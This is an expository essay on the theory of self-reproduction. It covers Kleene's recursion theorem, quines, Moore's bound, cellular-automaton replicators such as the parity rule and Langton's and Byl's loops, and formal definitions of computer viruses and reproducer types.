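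The biological route to the equation began with Rosen, who studied how organisms maintain themselves. He treated a metabolism as a function f that turns nutrients a into products b. The enzymes that perform f wear out, so the organism needs a second function Φ that regenerates f from the products, giving Φ(b) = f. The machinery for Φ also wears out, so a third function must regenerate Φ from f, and each new function needs another to regenerate it. Rosen ended this regress by assuming that only one Φ satisfies Φ(b) = f, so that f and b determine Φ.

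Rosen never gave an example. *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure* (Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues, 2006) supplied the first mathematical one and showed that Rosen's assumption can hold only if the set of possible metabolisms is far smaller than he supposed. The paper also replaced his term "replication" with "organizational invariance", because his theory describes how one network keeps its organization while its parts change, not how it produces a second network.

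Soto-Andrade and colleagues let Rosen's regress run forever instead of stopping it. This gives an endless sequence of functions Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on, with the rule

Φₙ₊₁(Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ.

As n goes to infinity, all three terms seem to approach the same limit f, and the rule becomes f(f) = f. In the arithmetical example, each function multiplies by 1 or 2 and keeps the remainder after division by 3. One sequence, starting from multiplication by 2, runs 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 and repeats. Applying the third term to the first gives 2 × 2 = 4, which leaves remainder 1, the second term.

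The sequence never settles down, so its "limit" is the whole infinite sequence. The paper omits the rigorous justification for passing to the limit. The equation holds term by term if we define applying the sequence to itself as applying each term to the term two places earlier, but that only restates the rule that generated the sequence.

A chemical example in the same paper is easier to interpret. It has three raw materials, S, T and U, and three reactions:

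- S and T combine into ST, with STU as the catalyst.
- S and U combine into SU, with STU as the catalyst.
- ST and U combine into STU, with SU as the catalyst.

Applying a set of molecules to itself means carrying out every reaction the set makes possible and collecting the results, together with any raw materials in the set. The set of all six molecules yields itself, so it solves the equation. The set {S, T, SU, STU}, which lacks U, yields {S, T, ST} and then {S, T}, which does not change further.

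The six-molecule network makes all its own catalysts, but S, T and U come from the environment, so it is closed in a weaker sense than Löfgren's Quine individual, which needs nothing from outside. The network also persists without multiplying. The equation describes a system that regenerates itself, but it would need a way to count separate copies to describe one that has offspring.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

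The alternative is to treat the machine as a program, which is a finite text distinct from the function it computes. A program can print its own text. The function's range then contains that text, not the function itself, so no loop of membership arises and the axiom of restriction is irrelevant.

We still have to show that such programs exist. The logician Stephen Kleene published a theorem in 1938 that guarantees it, now known as the second recursion theorem. Write run(p; x) for the output of program p on input x, and run(p; x, y) when there are two inputs. The theorem is that for every program p with two inputs there is a program q such that, for every r,

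run(q; r) = run(p; q, r).

Running q on r gives the same result as running p with the text of q as its first input and r as its second. A programmer can therefore write a program as if it had access to its own complete text. If p ignores r and prints its first input, then q prints its own text.

The proof needs only one auxiliary operation. Given a program x with two inputs, let S(x) be the program with one input r that runs x on the inputs x and r. To turn x into S(x) we only add some text that supplies x as the first input, so a program can do it. Then:

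1. Let m be the program that, on inputs x and r, works out S(x) and runs p on S(x) and r.
2. Let q be S(m).
3. By the definition of S, run(q; r) = run(m; m, r).
4. By the definition of m, run(m; m, r) = run(p; S(m), r), which is run(p; q, r).

In *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem*, Moschovakis calls the theorem's proof trivial and its applications deep. His first example is a self-reproducing Turing machine.

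The argument avoids circularity in the same way as von Neumann's construction. S works for any program, and m works for any x, before we set x equal to m.

### A program that prints itself

The trick is easiest to see in English. *The Recursion Theorem* (Finlayson, 2025) gives the instruction "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes:" followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who follows it writes the quoted words once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the whole text they were given.

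Moss, in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, carries this out in a tiny programming language whose programs are strings of two symbols, 1 and #. The machine has registers that hold strings of the same two symbols. The instruction 1# adds a 1 to the end of register 1, and the instruction 1## adds a #. Other instructions read a symbol, jump to another line or write in other registers. A self-printing program takes four steps to build:

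1. For any string x, write W(x) for the program that writes x in register 1. To get W(x), replace each 1 in x by 1# and each # by 1##. If x is 1##, for example, W(x) is 1#1##1##.
2. Write a program, diag, that turns any string x in register 1 into W(x) followed by x. It reads x one symbol at a time, keeps a plain copy in one register, builds W(x) in another, and finally joins the two.
3. Run diag on its own text. The result is W(diag) followed by diag. Call this program self.
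4. Run self with all registers empty. Its first part writes the text of diag in register 1. Its second part is diag, which turns that text into W(diag) followed by diag, and this is self.

The program diag contains no reference to itself and treats every string the same way. In Moss's listing, diag has 176 symbols and W(diag) has 426, so self has 602. W(diag), which stores the text, is about 2.4 times as long as diag, much as von Neumann's tapes are longer than the machines they describe.

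The program self also uses its description twice, but unlike von Neumann's automaton, it doesn't have to build anything from that description. Its working part consists of the same symbols as the description, so copying the description produces the working part. The program must also turn the description back into W(diag).

Errors have similar effects in the two designs. If an error in the first part of self makes it write y instead of diag, the output is W(y) followed by y, and the next program runs the altered text. If the error is in the second part and that part still works, the output is the original self without the error.

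The mathematicians C. Y. Lee and James Thatcher used the same arrangement for machines, and their approach was a forerunner of Laing's strategy of inferring a missing part. According to *Theoretical Background*, their machine's built-in part writes a description of the rest of the machine into memory, whereas Laing's builds a partial copy. Lee and Thatcher's built-in part plays the role of W(diag), and the rest of their machine plays the role of diag.

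Programmers call self-printing programs quines and have rules against trivial ones. Under the two rules Finlayson lists, a quine must not be empty and must not read its own text from a file. In many languages the empty program prints nothing and so prints itself, but it does no work. A program that opens its own file does very little work, because the operating system stores and supplies the text.

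### Offspring that differ by design

John Myhill's "The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction" (1964), reprinted in Burks's *Essays on Cellular Automata* (1970), applies Kleene's theorem to machines that build machines. Suppose that machines have descriptions, and that a machine that has computed a description can build the machine described. Let f be any computable rule for turning one description into another. The theorem then provides a machine, with description q, that builds the machine f(q) describes. This machine replicates itself if f leaves descriptions unchanged, and if f adds a component, the offspring has a component that its parent lacks.

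The offspring of such a machine might be sterile. We can get a line that continues by giving the program a number. By the theorem, there is a program q that, given n, prints the program "run q on n + 1". The programs "run q on 0", "run q on 1" and so on form an endless line in which each prints the next and no two are the same. Moss sets a sequence of this kind as an exercise, along with twin programs that are different but print each other. We can make the twins by alternating the number between 0 and 1. They resemble Löfgren's symbiotic pair, although they take no input and require no new axiom.

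In a line of self-reproducing machines, each machine can prove more than its parent. Suppose the first machine prints the theorems of a sound theory of arithmetic, and each machine builds a successor whose theory adds an axiom stating that the parent's theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the parent cannot prove that axiom, so each successor proves at least one theorem that its parent cannot.

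This bears on von Neumann's question of how complexity can rise over the generations, but what it shows depends on how complexity is measured. Anyone who has the founder's description and the number n can compute the nth descendant by generating each descendant in turn. The descendant's Kolmogorov complexity therefore exceeds the founder's by at most about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant. After a million generations, that is about 40 bits plus the constant. By this measure the descendants hardly become more complex, although each can prove things that its parent could not. The founder determines the whole line, whereas a mutation can add something that can't be computed from the founder.

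### What the theorem leaves out

Kleene's recursion theorem answers the objection that a thing can't contain a full description of itself. The self-reproducing program it provides stores the text of only one part and computes the other part from it, so there is no infinite regress. Rosen's paradox doesn't arise for programs, or for machines that work from a finite description.

But self only prints a string in a register, and the string does nothing until someone loads it as a program. Von Neumann's automaton builds its offspring in the same medium as itself and starts it running. Any computationally universal language has self-printing programs, but a machine that can print a complete description of itself may be unable to build a copy.

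The theorem also doesn't account for space or material. The registers in Moss's machine can grow to any length, and adding symbols uses up no material. The program and its output never need to occupy the same place, whereas parent and offspring can in von Neumann's grid.

A program that produces itself still needs something to run it. Kampis illustrates this in *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment* with LISP, a programming language in which programs can rewrite their own text while they run. However much a program rewrites, the interpreter that runs it stays the same. A more capable program could also rewrite the interpreter, and then the operating system, but it would eventually reach the processor chip, whose workings were fixed when it was made. Kampis concludes that complete self-modification is impossible as long as we can separate the program from the machine.

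The designer of a language decides how much of the copying its interpreter does. Suppose we add to Moss's language an instruction, P, that prints the text of whatever program contains it. The program consisting of P alone prints itself. So does the program self, which doesn't use P and still works in the enlarged language. If we look only at programs and their outputs, the two are equally good self-printers. But the interpreter copies the text when it runs P, as the photocopier copies the page, while for self it only adds symbols, reads them and jumps between lines, as it would for any other program.

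## Patterns, crystals and viruses that are copied by their surroundings

The dynamical law of a cellular automaton can copy a pattern the way the instruction P copies a program, while the pattern itself does nothing. Edward Moore's definition of self-reproduction includes such patterns because it counts copies regardless of what made them.

### Moore's definition and his bound

Moore's paper "Machine Models of Self-Reproduction" appeared in 1962, and Burks reprinted it in *Essays on Cellular Automata*. For a pattern alone in a blank grid, Moore's definition requires only that the number of copies eventually exceed any given number. The copies can't overlap, but they don't have to last. The count can go from two to four and back to two, as long as it later reaches higher and higher numbers.

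Freitas and Merkle note that Moore also set upper bounds on how fast a population of copies can grow. In a plane, the number of copies after t steps can grow no faster than t². The reason is that a cell's next state depends only on the cells next to it, so an influence travels at most one cell per step. Suppose the original pattern just fits in a rectangle a cells wide and b cells high. After t steps, everything that isn't blank lies in a rectangle of a + 2t by b + 2t cells. Each copy takes up ab cells of its own, so the number of copies is at most

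(a + 2t)(b + 2t) / ab = (1 + 2t/a)(1 + 2t/b).

A pattern of 10 by 10 cells can have at most 40,401 copies after a thousand steps. In a single row of cells, a pattern a cells long can have at most 1 + 2t/a copies after t steps.

The bound matters for definitions that require a particular rate of growth. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* mentions a proposal from soft-matter physics to call a system self-reproducing if the number of copies grows exponentially while building blocks are in excess. No pattern in a grid, including von Neumann's automaton, can sustain exponential growth, because a population that doubles at regular intervals eventually exceeds any multiple of t². The proposal suits a stirred test tube, where new copies keep meeting fresh building blocks, but in a grid, copies surrounded by other copies soon run out of blank cells.

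### The parity rule copies every pattern

One rule for a single row of cells makes each cell the sum modulo 2 of its two neighbours, so a cell becomes 1 if exactly one neighbour is 1, and 0 otherwise. The cell's own value doesn't count, unlike in the two-dimensional parity rule that Sipper describes. The table shows what happens to the pattern 1101.

| Step | The row, from its first 1 to its last | Isolated copies of 1101 |
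|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1101 | one |
| 1 | 111001 | none |
| 2 | 11011101 | none, but two that touch |
| 3 | 1110101001 | none |
| 4 | 110100001101 | two |
| 12 | 1101000011010000110100001101 | four |
| 16 | 1101, then 28 zeros, then 1101 | two |

A little algebra explains the table. Let L be the operation that moves the whole row one cell to the left, and R the operation that moves it one cell to the right. Adding two rows means adding them cell by cell, modulo 2. One step of the rule is then F = L + R, and two steps are

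F² = (L + R)² = L² + LR + RL + R².

LR and RL both put the pattern back where it started, and a pattern added to itself modulo 2 is blank. The two middle terms therefore cancel, so F² = L² + R². Squaring again gives F⁴ = L⁴ + R⁴, and in general, with n = 2^k,

Fⁿ = Lⁿ + Rⁿ.

After n steps, any pattern has become two copies of itself, one n cells to the left and the other n cells to the right. The copies don't overlap if the pattern is at most 2n cells wide, and if it is narrower than that, blank cells separate them.

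To get more copies, we run the rule for n + 2n + 4n + … steps, with m terms in the sum. Each term doubles the number of copies, so we get 2^m copies spaced 2n cells apart. We can make m as large as we like, so every finite pattern that isn't blank is self-reproducing by Moore's definition. The proof also explains why there are four copies at step 12 but only two at step 16, since 12 is the sum of two terms, 4 + 8, and 16 is a single term.

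The pattern 1101 multiplies as fast as possible. With n = 2, there are two touching copies after 2 steps, four after 6 and eight after 14. These counts equal the upper bound at those steps, which is 1 + t/2 copies after t steps for any pattern four cells wide if only neighbouring cells affect one another.

The proof works for any pattern. A record of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, appears as two copies after 524,288 steps. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* gives the corresponding proof for a plane in which each cell adds up its four neighbours, and allows a cell to hold several bits. Five bits are enough to label von Neumann's 29 states, so we could write his whole automaton, including its tape, into such a grid, and the rule would copy it repeatedly. The automaton would never read a mark or extend an arm, because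 the grid follows a different rule from von Neumann's. As the paper points out, requiring the parent to be complex therefore doesn't exclude the parity rule.

There are many rules of this kind. Sayama and Nehaniv mention those in which a cell becomes the sum of its neighbours modulo any prime p. These work because every term of (L + R)^p except the first and the last is a multiple of p and so equals zero modulo p. Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin noticed the effect around 1961. Wolfram calls it an almost trivial form of self-reproduction and says that essentially any additive rule, in any number of dimensions, shows it. A rule is additive if the history of two patterns added together is the sum of their separate histories.

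Additivity also shows the problem with calling 1101 a self-replicator. Under the rule, each 1 develops as if the others weren't there. After four steps, each of the three 1s has turned into two, and because all three move by the same distance, the arrangement reappears. The pattern replicates only in the sense that its cells do so side by side, and its organization contributes nothing. Most of Lohn and Reggia's extra conditions don't exclude it, because it has more than one non-blank cell, it changes shape on the way, and its copies are isolated by step 4. Only their condition that the pattern must itself create the replicas could exclude it, and that condition is the hardest to check.

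### A cell that turns its neighbours on

In a still simpler automaton, a live cell stays live and makes all eight of its neighbours live. A single live cell becomes a 3 by 3 block after one step and a 5 by 5 block after two, so there are (2t + 1)² live cells after t steps. If every live cell is a copy of the first, this is the most copies that Moore's bound allows for a one-cell pattern.

But it isn't clear that these are copies. The original cell had only blank cells around it, and after the first step no live cell does. Sayama and Nehaniv therefore say that spreading activation technically violates Moore's criterion, though they point out that lone cells under many similar one-dimensional rules satisfy it.

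If copies must have a blank border, the spreading cell never multiplies. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* proves this by counting connected pieces. Each step adds a layer one cell thick to every piece, so pieces can merge but no new piece can appear, and a grid that starts with one piece always has one. Requiring a border distinguishes growth from replication, but it doesn't exclude the parity rule, which leaves clear gaps between its copies.

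Sayama and Nehaniv compare the spreading cell to a prion, a protein that can fold into either a healthy shape or one that causes disease. A misfolded prion makes healthy proteins with the same sequence of amino acids take on its shape. Sayama and Nehaniv argue that if prions counted as individuals, so would the single cells of a spreading automaton, which clearly shouldn't. In both cases, the offspring's material is already there and only its state changes. But that is true of everything in a cellular automaton, including von Neumann's machine. Prions are also separate molecules that can drift apart, while the automaton's live cells stay packed together. So the case for counting prions as individuals seems stronger than the comparison suggests.

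### Crystals and inheritable mutation

A crystal grows when molecules from its surroundings settle on its surface in the same arrangement as the molecules already there. Von Neumann observed in 1949 that growing crystals are self-reproductive "by any naive definition of self-reproduction", although nobody is willing to call them that. While the crystal stays in one piece, we can say, as we did of the spreading cell, that one thing has got bigger. That answer fails once the crystal breaks, because each fragment can start a new crystal.

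Von Neumann's remedy was to require inheritable mutation. This suited his aims for the machines, which, according to *From Idea to Reality*, were supposed to evolve, carry out operations besides reproducing, and eventually become complex enough to solve difficult problems. A perfect crystal fails the test because it has no variants to pass on. A flaw in a real crystal would count as an inherited change if it reappeared in every later layer and the crystal's fragments carried it with them.

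The parity rule is a harder test for the remedy. A row that starts with 1101 contains two copies of it at step 4. If the left copy is then changed to 1001, the row at step 12 contains 1001, 1101, 1001 and 1101, with four blank cells between neighbours. Each copy has produced two offspring identical to itself, including the altered one. Any other change is inherited too, unless it erases the copy altogether, because the rule copies every pattern. A random change to von Neumann's automaton is most probably lethal, so 1101 is a much better self-reproducer if we go by the share of mutations that offspring inherit.

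So the remedy excludes perfect crystals but admits a pattern that arguably does even less of its own copying. Sayama and Nehaniv adopt von Neumann's requirement as their criterion, and say it guarantees that a reproducer could in principle be an individual in an evolutionary process. They also list modulo-p rules among the trivial cases, which is hard to reconcile with the criterion because patterns under those rules meet it.

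Patterns under the parity rule don't meet all the conditions on their list for Darwinian evolution, which includes differences in fitness and a struggle over limited space and resources. The patterns have heredity, and someone outside the grid can supply the variation. But two patterns of the same width always have the same number of copies at the same steps, so neither can be fitter. They don't compete for space either, because patterns that land on the same cells add up. In the example, the normal and altered lines collide at step 16. Their copies cancel except where they differ, which leaves 1001 at the left end of the row, 1101 at the right end and three lone 1s in between.

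We might therefore strengthen the remedy by requiring that some inherited changes affect how well the offspring replicate. That would exclude the parity rule, but it wouldn't tell us directly whether the parent does the copying, because a law could do all the copying and still copy some patterns more often than others. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* uses a better test, which is to remove part of the parent and see whether the rest still multiplies.

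### Trivial and non-trivial replicators

Some authors distinguish trivial from nontrivial replicators by the replicators' own characteristics. In *The Algorithmic Origins of Life*, the physicists Sara Walker and Paul Davies class crystals, viruses, computer viruses, strands of molecules that copy themselves without enzymes, and Penrose's blocks as trivial, and living cells and von Neumann's automaton as nontrivial.

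In the 1950s, the geneticist Lionel Penrose built mechanical replicators out of blocks. The simplest version has two kinds of block, A and B, with hooks on their sides. Shaking a tray of loose blocks doesn't join them. But if the tray already contains a linked pair, it tilts the loose blocks that bump into it so that they hook together in the same arrangement, either AB or BA. The surroundings supply the blocks and the shaking, and the parent pair passes on only its arrangement.

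Walker and Davies list several features of trivial replication. The building blocks aren't much simpler than the finished object. The replicator has no explicit program and relies on the surrounding physics and chemistry, so only a limited set of objects can replicate this way. An algorithm much shorter than the object can also specify it. For a crystal, the algorithm can describe one small unit and give an instruction to repeat it. They describe a non-trivial replicator as incompressible, meaning that specifying it takes an algorithm about as complex as the replicator itself.

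The last mark misclassifies several cases, although it is meant to make the division precise. The record of a million coin tosses is incompressible, yet the parity rule copies it without any program. Von Neumann's automaton compresses well because it contains the same information twice, as a machine and as a description of that machine. Nobili and Pesavento's version has 6,329 machine cells with 32 possible states each, or about 32,000 bits, and a tape of 145,315 bits. A program that includes the code's rules can compute the tape from the machine, so the whole automaton can be specified in roughly 32,000 bits plus a fixed amount for the program, less than a fifth of its written-out length. A large crystal compresses far more, but this is a difference of degree. Any replicator that carries a full description of its own machinery will have this kind of redundancy.

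A virus also fits poorly on the trivial side. Its genome isn't a repeating unit, and it contains explicit instructions that the host cell's machinery carries out. The virus depends on its host because it has no machinery of its own to read them. But this dependence gives it little in common with crystals, which have no instructions.

The first mark, about building blocks, is more useful, though it doesn't draw a sharp line. Von Neumann had already warned that parts as complicated as whole organisms would have the functions we wanted to explain. He also thought that choosing single atoms or molecules would obscure the problem with questions about the structure of matter. He knew of no rigorous rule for choosing the right size of part and left it to common sense. A pair of Penrose's blocks is only slightly more complex than two loose blocks, whereas von Neumann's automaton is vastly more complex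 than any of its parts, and many possible replicators fall in between.

Walker and Davies accept that trivial replicators can evolve by natural selection, so their division has a different purpose from von Neumann's requirement of inheritable mutation. They want to know when a chemical system began to keep its instructions separate from the machinery that carries them out, and they doubt that a system made of a single kind of molecule could ever do this.

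### Viruses as members of a set

Computer viruses, which Walker and Davies count as trivial, have formal definitions. Fred Cohen, who began the theory of computer viruses in the 1980s, defined them for Turing machines. A set V of symbol sequences is a viral set for a Turing machine M if, whenever M starts at the beginning of a sequence v in V, it later writes some member v′ of V elsewhere on the tape, without overlapping v. A sequence is a virus for M if it belongs to such a set.

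The offspring v′ doesn't have to be a copy of v. This "same class" standard of resemblance suits programs whose text changes from one generation to the next. Cohen identified a virus with the set of forms it can take, as Webster and Malcolm put it in *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances* (2007). If V has one member, the definition requires exact copying. V can also have two members that produce each other, like the twin programs that print each other, or infinitely many, with each member producing a new one.

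How strict this standard is depends on the choice of V. If V and W are both viral sets for M, so is their union, because each member still has offspring in its original set. The union of all M's viral sets is therefore the largest one, and it may contain any number of unrelated lines. V can even be the set of all sequences. Any machine that always writes at least one symbol further along the tape then counts as reproducing whatever it starts on, since that symbol is itself a sequence. To judge how alike parent and offspring are, we need the smallest viral sets.

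Cohen also showed that a sequence is a virus only relative to a machine. For any finite sequence v, there is a machine for which v is a virus. We can build one by storing v in the machine's table of rules and having the machine move past v and write v again. No sequence is a virus for a machine that halts as soon as it starts. This agrees with von Neumann's general remark in 1949 that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without specifying the milieu in which it operates.

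Cohen's definition requires a second sequence to follow the first, but it doesn't require the first to have caused the second. The machine in this proof writes v no matter what was on the tape to begin with, so the offspring would appear even if the parent had never been there. Cohen also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every machine and every sequence, whether the sequence is a virus, so his definition can't serve as a general method of detection.

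In 1988 Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist who had supervised Cohen's work, published a definition that replaces the tape with computable functions. It treats a virus not as a program but as a computable function v that turns any program i into an infected program v(i). On any given input, either all infected programs behave alike, whatever they were before, or each behaves as its original would have, except that v may have transformed some of the programs in its output. The infected programs can differ from one another as much as their originals did, but the same function produces them all, so the "self" here is a way of changing programs rather than a particular text.

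In the 2000s Guillaume Bonfante, Matthieu Kaczmarek and Jean-Yves Marion made the virus a program again. Let B be a computable function that takes a program v and a target p and gives the program that results when v spreads to p. In the notation for running programs used earlier, v is a virus for B if, for every p and x,

run(v; p, x) = run(B(v, p); x).

Running v with the target p as an input does the same thing as running the combined program on its own. By Kleene's recursion theorem, such a v exists for every computable B. This is nearly the reverse of Cohen's result that every sequence is a virus for some machine, because here every computable way of spreading has a program that is a virus for it.

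Here too, some choices of B leave nothing to copy. If B ignores v and returns the target p unchanged, the condition becomes run(v; p, x) = run(p; x), which holds whenever v is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The interpreter satisfies the definition even though no part of it appears in p. B, which is part of the environment in this definition, alone determines whether any of v survives in the result.

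### Four types of reproducer

The definitions so far accept or reject a whole case, although the environment may do only part of the copying. Webster and Malcolm instead ask separately whether a reproducer has its own description and whether it has its own mechanism for making an offspring from a description. They borrow the word "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for an opportunity for action that an environment offers an animal, such as the chance to climb a tree to safety. In their version, either the reproducer itself or something else may afford it the description and the mechanism.

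| Type | Description | Mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | its own | its own | von Neumann's automaton with its tape |
| II | its own | at least partly from outside | T4, a virus that infects bacteria |
| III | at least partly from outside | its own | von Neumann's automaton without its tape; a compiler |
| IV | at least partly from outside | at least partly from outside | a photocopied page; a glider |

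The virus T4 attaches to a bacterium and injects its genetic material, which the bacterium then uses to make new copies of the virus. A compiler translates programs into a form the computer can run. Given its own source code, it produces a copy of itself, even though it doesn't contain that code. A glider is a small pattern in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

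Only Type IV counts as trivial, so viruses such as T4 are non-trivial, although Walker and Davies call them trivial. The classification also allows differences of degree, with Types I and IV at the corners of a space. T4 injects its DNA itself, so it depends less on outside help than a damaged T4 that can't, though both are Type II.

The formal version begins with a model, which lists a system's possible states, the entities in each state, and the actions that lead from one state to another. If an entity e affords an action to another entity r, then in any state that contains r, the action is possible exactly when e is present too. An action that r affords itself must therefore be possible in every state that contains r. A reproducer is Type I if it affords itself all the actions that obtain its description and all those that build its offspring.

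Strictly, von Neumann's automaton doesn't meet this condition, because it can be present and still be unable to build anything, either on a lake with no parts or in a grid where other patterns block its arm. To keep it in Type I, we have to leave such states out of the model or treat the supply of parts and space as part of the laws.

The choice of model can also move a case from one type to another. Webster and Malcolm classify a self-copying program as Type III when they treat the operating system as part of the laws of the program's world. When they treat the operating system as a separate entity, the same program is Type IV and so trivial. They attribute this to the choice of model, not to a fault in the scheme, and suggest that it may be useful to draw the line between laws and entities differently for different purposes. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much a program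 relies on particular software. But we can't use the types to decide whether something really replicates itself until we have decided what belongs to the dynamical law and what belongs to the environment.

That decision matters for their classification of gliders. They put the glider in Type IV because the transition rule, the law of the grid, provides its mechanism. But von Neumann's automaton also does nothing without a transition rule, and they put it in Type I. Both depend on an outside helper if the rule counts as one. If the rule counts as law, the glider needs no other entity and seems to belong in Type I, as does 1101 under the parity rule. They have in mind that the automaton's arrangement of parts does work that the rule wouldn't do for just any pattern, but their definition of an affordance doesn't express this difference.

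Whether the glider reproduces depends on the definition. There is one glider before and one after, so it never meets Moore's definition. Webster and Malcolm's basic notion of reproduction requires only that the reproducer, a copy of it or some possible offspring be present at the end. They accept that this covers things that merely persist. Their awkward examples include a pen on a desk, which under this notion reproduces itself from one instant to the next.

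They end by conjecturing that every reproducer outside Type I must, at some point, become part of a larger complex that is Type I with respect to it. T4 and the bacterium form such a complex once the virus has injected its genetic material. The conjecture seems close to true by definition, because a reproducer that lacks a description or a mechanism must get it from somewhere, and the reproducer and its sources together have both. The complex itself doesn't reproduce, however. An infected bacterium makes more T4, not more infected bacteria, and photocopying a page produces another page but not another photocopier.

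## Langton's loop and replication without a universal constructor

Webster and Malcolm's four types leave open how much a parent must do for itself for its replication to count as nontrivial. Earlier authors were stricter and, according to Langton, generally required a self-reproducing pattern to be a universal constructor. Such a machine's output depends on its tape as well as on the dynamical law. The pattern 1101 under the parity rule fails this test because no description can make it build a different machine.

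Langton agreed that universal construction is sufficient for self-reproduction but denied that it is necessary. He objected that requiring it excludes all natural organisms as well as trivial cases of self-reproduction, since no organism has been shown to be a universal constructor. He thought it even less likely that the first self-replicating molecules were universal constructors. Whether the objection holds depends on what a universal constructor must be able to build. A cell's ribosomes join amino acids in whatever order a messenger RNA specifies, so a cell is arguably a universal constructor of protein chains. But no known cell can build an arbitrary organism from that organism's genome.

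Langton's replacement criterion keeps the two uses of the description in von Neumann's design. The parent must interpret its stored information as instructions for building the offspring and also copy that information, uninterpreted, into the offspring. Langton called these uses "translation" and "transcription", after the processes in cells, though biologists call the copying of DNA into DNA "replication". A machine that can build only itself may satisfy this criterion.

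Sayama and Nehaniv point out that Langton's criterion doesn't recognize replication by self-inspection, in which the parent has no separate instructions. They add that this arguably includes the RNA strands that, according to some theories of the origin of life, replicated by acting as templates. If so, the criterion excludes some of the early molecules that Langton wanted to include when he dropped the requirement of universal construction.

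### How the loop works

Langton took his parts from Codd's eight-state automaton. Its wires are rows of "core" cells in state 1, with a sheath of cells in state 2 on both sides. A signal is a pair of cells moving along the core, with a state from 4 to 7 in front and a 0 behind. Where a wire branches, a copy of the signal travels down each branch. If a wire forms a ring with an arm leading off it, a signal can circulate indefinitely, and a copy travels down the arm each time the signal passes.

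Codd used these rings only for timing, but Langton realized that a ring could also store a program. A ring doesn't need a reading head that moves along a tape, and it doesn't need a decoder if the stored signals themselves direct construction.

The program still has to fit into the ring. Langton made the ring square so that the program needs instructions for only one side and one corner, and can repeat them four times. If each side takes n extensions and a turn, the ring has 4(n + 1) core cells. Under Codd's law, extending a wire by one cell takes a sequence of signals at least six cells long, and a turn takes four more signals. The program is therefore too long for the ring, however large the ring is.

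So Langton changed the law. A single signal, 7-0, now extends the wire by one cell, two 4-0 signals turn it left, and signals can follow each other at intervals of three cells. The program takes up 3(n + 2) cells, which fits if n is at least 2. Langton's loop has n = 6, so its program fills 24 of the ring's 28 core cells. It replicates as follows:

1. Six 7-0 signals and two 4-0 signals circulate counterclockwise. A copy of each goes down a short arm at the ring's lower right corner.
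2. At the end of the arm, the 7-0 signals extend it by six cells and the 4-0 signals turn it left. The first turn is complete by step 35.
3. The second turn is complete by step 70 and the third by step 105. Each takes 35 steps because the signals need 28 steps to go round the parent and another seven to cover the length just added to the arm.
4. After three left turns, the arm runs into its own side at about step 124 and fuses with it, forming a second ring. Signals that enter this ring no longer reach an open end, so they keep circulating as the offspring's program.
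5. Signals collide at the new junction and produce two others. One, in state 5, travels back to the parent, removing the connection on its way, and starts a new arm at the parent's next corner. The other, in state 6, enters the offspring and starts its first arm.
6. After 151 steps, the offspring is an exact copy of the parent at step 0.

By then signals are already moving up the parent's new arm. The original pattern has 86 non-blank cells and fits in a 10-by-15 rectangle. The eight 0s behind the signals are in the same state as empty space, so they don't count towards the 86.

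In von Neumann's automaton, an active machine works on a passive description. Langton notes that his loop reverses these roles, because the description moves and the body is essentially passive. The description is also much shorter than the body. Its eight signals specify one side and a corner but not the sheath, which the transition law adds around each new core cell. The copier is just a branch in a wire, where the law duplicates each arriving signal.

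If a loop's arm runs into another loop, the loop withdraws the arm and blocks its own wire, which erases its program signal by signal. The colony therefore grows like a coral reef, with active loops at the edge and empty rings inside. Although the loops all start out identical, the first has four offspring and each of those has only two. An empty ring still looks much like its parent but can't replicate, so the number of working copies grows with the colony's edge rather than its area.

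### Smaller loops and larger shares for the law

*Self-Reproduction in Small Cellular Automata* (Byl, 1989) showed that a structure much simpler than Langton's loop can reproduce itself. Byl removed the inner wall of the sheath, made one signal sufficient for a left turn, and combined the functions of states 5 and 6. The resulting loop has 12 cells with six possible states each and copies itself in 25 steps. This contradicted an assumption R. C. Newman had made when estimating the probability of life arising by chance, that Langton's loop was close to the simplest possible self-reproducer.

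Reggia, Chou and Lohn (1998), in *Cellular Automata Models of Self-Replicating Systems*, describe how to replace the sheath, which had seemed necessary for telling left from right, with a temporary cap on the end of the growing arm. If some states have a direction, like von Neumann's transmission states, the cap is unnecessary too. The smallest of these loops has five cells.

The table uses their counts of the rules that change a cell's state during replication. They give Byl's loop 26 steps because they also wait for the parent to return to its initial state. The last column is the number of rules divided by the number of cells.

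| Loop | Cells | States per cell | Steps | Rules | Rules per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langton's | 86 | 8 | 151 | 101 | 1.2 |
| Langton's, without its sheath | 32 | 8 | 150 | 104 | 3.3 |
| Byl's | 12 | 6 | 26 | 60 | 5.0 |
| Six cells, some states with a direction | 6 | 8 | 10 | 31 | 5.2 |
| Five cells | 5 | 6 | 17 | 35 | 7.0 |

The rule table mostly shrinks too, so the designers haven't simply moved complexity from the loop into the rules. But the loop shrinks much faster. There are only 7,776 ways to fill five cells with six states, so choosing one of them specifies very little of the process, and the 35 rules have to specify the rest.

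Byl's smallest designs show the trade-off more directly, because the versions with fewer cells needed more rules. His 12-cell loop works with 57 rules, by his way of counting. An 11-cell version needed 59, and a 10-cell version, which makes two copies and then stops reproducing, needed 63. Under the 59 rules, an eight-cell pattern can also produce an 11-cell offspring, with the rules supplying the three extra cells. That offspring then makes exact copies of itself.

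Sayama and Nehaniv doubt that the smallest loops are non-trivial compared with patterns that the law simply copies. They suggest that the loops look complex only to an observer who knows how researchers arrived at them. In Reggia and colleagues' six-cell loop, the whole program is two signals, one for "extend" and one for "extend and turn left". They circulate, split at the branch and act at the end of the arm, so the loop formally meets Langton's criterion. But someone who had never seen Langton's loop could just as well say that the rule table turns one small pattern into two.

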